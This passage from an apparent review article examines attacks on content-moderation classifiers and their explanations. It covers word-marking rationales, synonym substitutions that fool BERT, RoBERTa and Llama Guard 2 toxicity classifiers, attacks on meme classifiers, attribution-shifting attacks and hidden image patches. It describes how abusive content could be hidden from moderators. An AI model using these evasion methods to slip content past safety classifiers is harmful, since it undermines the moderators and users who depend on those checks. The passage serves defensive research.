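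Their system contains a network that chooses which words to mark and a predictor that scores the comment from the marked words. They added a second predictor, the adversary, which tries to recognise the attack from the unmarked words. If $z_t$ is 1 when the system marks word $t$ and 0 otherwise, the marking network minimises

$$[f(x,z)-y]^2+\lambda_1\lVert z\rVert+\lambda_1\lambda_2\sum_t|z_t-z_{t-1}|+\lambda_3[f_2(x,1-z)-f_2(x,0)]^2.$$

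Here $y$ is the comment's true score, $f$ is the main predictor and $f_2$ is the adversary. The first term favours markings that let the main predictor get the score right. The next two favour marking few words and keeping them in unbroken phrases. The last is large when the unmarked words still help the adversary predict the score. In the forum example, marking only "sale" would leave "buy" for the adversary to use, so the network would do better to mark both.

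The adversary could use the number of missing words as a shortcut, since a comment with many gaps probably contained an attack. To prevent this, Carton and colleagues swapped the markings of high-scoring and low-scoring comments in about half of the training cases. They also set the main predictor's score for an empty explanation to 0.05 instead of about 0.5, because a comment with nothing to mark should count as harmless.

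Forty students highlighted the attacks in a set of comments, and the table compares each system with the majority view on 540 of those comments. Precision is the share of the words marked by the system that the students also marked. Recall is the share of the students' marked words that the system found.

| Explanation | Precision | Recall | F1 | Attacks at least partly marked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
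| LIME on an ordinary network | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 96% |
| Original marking system | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 83% |
| With the lower default score | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 86% |
| With the lower default and the adversary | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 87% |
| Average student | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 69% |

Adding the adversary raised recall from 0.49 to 0.58 without lowering precision. But the share of attacks the system marked at least in part rose by only one percentage point, so most of the gain probably came from marking more words in attacks it had already found. There may have been few attacks left to find, because the system without the adversary already tended to mark more phrases than it needed.

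This difference matters if someone deliberately hides content in text that the explanation leaves unmarked. A post could contain a mild violation that the classifier marks and a more serious one that it does not. A busy moderator who read only the marked words might judge the whole post by the mild violation, or restore it after the author explained that one phrase. Carton and colleagues did not test deliberate hiding, so this risk is inferred from their results. Their model's adversary should reduce the risk, but it can only find abuse that it has learned to recognise, and in their examples the system handled sarcasm poorly.

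### How easily the classifiers themselves fail

A hostile author may not need to mislead the explanation if small changes of wording can fool the classifier. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, tested such changes against BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, using human-written comments from Jigsaw and machine-generated statements about minority groups from ToxiGen. The attack succeeded on 33% to 69% of the texts, depending on the classifier and dataset.

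The researchers then looked for the parts of each network that the attack exploited. An attention head is a component that controls which other words the network draws on as it processes each word, and each of these networks has 144. They turned off heads and measured how much accuracy recovered on the attacked texts.

| Classifier and data | Attack success | Recovery, one head off | Recovery, five heads off |
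| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, Jigsaw | 67.9% | 50.5 points | 84.9 points |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 32.6% | 70.4 points | 76.7 points |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 69.1% | 23.6 points | 34.1 points |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 60.8% | 23.5 points | 38.9 points |

Accuracy before recovery is near zero, but this baseline appears to include only texts on which the attack had already succeeded, so it does not mean that the classifiers failed on all texts.

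The Jigsaw results are also weaker evidence of a defence against abuse than they appear. Only 583 of the 7,400 Jigsaw comments were toxic. The attack on BERT succeeded on 5,026, so at least 88% of its successes were harmless comments that it made look toxic. For RoBERTa, the share was at least 76%. In both networks, the head the researchers turned off helps detect toxic comments. Turning it off pushes verdicts towards "harmless", which would correct most of these errors without making the classifier better at catching disguised abuse.

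The loss of accuracy also depends on the mix of comments. With two heads off, accuracy on Jigsaw's natural mix, which is 7.9% toxic, fell by 0.2 points for BERT and 0.6 for RoBERTa. When half of the comments were toxic, turning off just one head lowered accuracy by 5.0 points for BERT and 11.6 for RoBERTa. A queue of flagged posts contains a far higher share of abuse than a site as a whole, so the defence could reduce accuracy substantially there.

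One head also had a strong effect in Llama Guard 2, a larger safety model, where turning it off recovered 37.3 points on ToxiGen. Furniturewala and Zubiaga did not measure whether doing so worsened performance on ordinary text.

Earlier work found similar weaknesses in meme classifiers, which must interpret a picture and its caption together. *HateProof* (Aggarwal, Mathew and colleagues, 2023) tested nine simple alterations that require no knowledge of the model. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless memes, fell by up to 10% according to the abstract, but by up to 28% in the results. Changes to the image generally did more harm than changes to the text. The best defence helped on average on two of the three datasets and made results worse on the third.

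These models are old, so the figures are a poor guide to the models platforms use now. Neither study tested whether explanations changed along with the verdicts.

### Moving a text explanation while the label stays the same

*Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) describes the closest text equivalent of a verdict-preserving attack. The program replaces some of the words in a text with words of similar meaning, chosen to change the attributions as much as possible while keeping the classifier's label the same. It requires access to the classifier's scores and explanations, but not its weights or gradients.

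The tests covered six kinds of network on news, film reviews, business reviews and fake news, using plain gradients, integrated gradients and attention weights as explanations. In every case, the attack changed the attributions more than random synonyms did. In one news story, the correlation between the word scores before and after the attack fell to −0.07, while the classifier's confidence in the correct topic fell only from 0.99 to 0.97.

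The synonym attack in that example also changed the sentence's meaning by replacing "rumsfeld" with "clinton", although the topic is still world news. Ivankay and colleagues call the changes imperceptible based on automatic similarity scores, which evidently miss some changes in meaning. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (2022) gives more weight to how noticeable the changes are.

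The altered texts also affected classifiers and explanation methods that the program had not targeted, though less strongly. A fixed list of replacements changed the explanations without any queries to the classifier under attack. Keeping the model secret would therefore only partly protect a platform, as Carlini and Farid found with image detectors.

Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind on a moderation classifier. The fake-news data come closest, but recognising an unreliable article is a different task from recognising harassment. Li and Yin included toxic text in their experiment with altered explanations, but they changed the scores that people saw and left the posts unchanged.

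### Which forensic findings should transfer

Attacks that move a heatmap should work on image moderation classifiers. Ghorbani, Dombrowski and their colleagues attacked networks that recognise ordinary objects, and X-Shift moved the heatmaps of CLIP. A classifier for weapons or nudity has more in common with these networks than a forgery detector does. Text classifiers probably have a similar weakness, given Ivankay and colleagues' results, but an attacker has less freedom with words than with pixels because the moderator can read every replacement.

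A misleading saliency explanation should usually do less harm in content moderation than in forensics. If the heatmap for a violent photograph highlights an empty wall, the moderator can still see the violence. The risk is greater with long posts and videos, where a moderator may rely on the explanation to decide what to look at.

A patch that makes a banned image pass as acceptable is a greater concern. Subramanya and colleagues' hidden patches should carry over to content moderation for the same reason as the heatmap attacks. A person would easily recognise the banned content, but if moderators see only what the classifier flags, none of them will see the image unless a user reports it or it falls in a random sample that the platform checks.

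The autoencoder artefact should not matter to a classifier that detects insults or weapons. These classifiers have other shortcuts, such as the political terms that Dhara and Sheth noticed. Those shortcuts are easier to find because an attribution method can mark the specific word in a post, and a moderator can then judge whether it is abusive in context. Müller's review found that heatmaps helped people most consistently when they had to spot misleading cues of this sort, so heatmaps may be more useful for checking moderation classifiers than forgery detectors.

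Studies of content moderation also need trivial controls. In Carton and colleagues' study, a simple model that marked individual attacking words found only 12% of the words that students had highlighted. Yet when evaluators counted an attack as found if the system had marked any part of it, this model had the best F1 score of any system, 0.64 against 0.61 for the version with the adversary. A list of swear words might do nearly as well without using the classifier, much as a blob at the centre did in Kuturin and colleagues' tests on edited photographs.

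Moderation also lacks a clear correct answer, whereas a forensic test can get one from a record of the edit. In Carton and colleagues' study, student annotators agreed only moderately on which comments were attacks (0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and less on which words were (0.41). A platform's policy might define attacks differently. An explanation that disagrees with one set of annotations is therefore not necessarily wrong, and the correct markings may change when the policy does.
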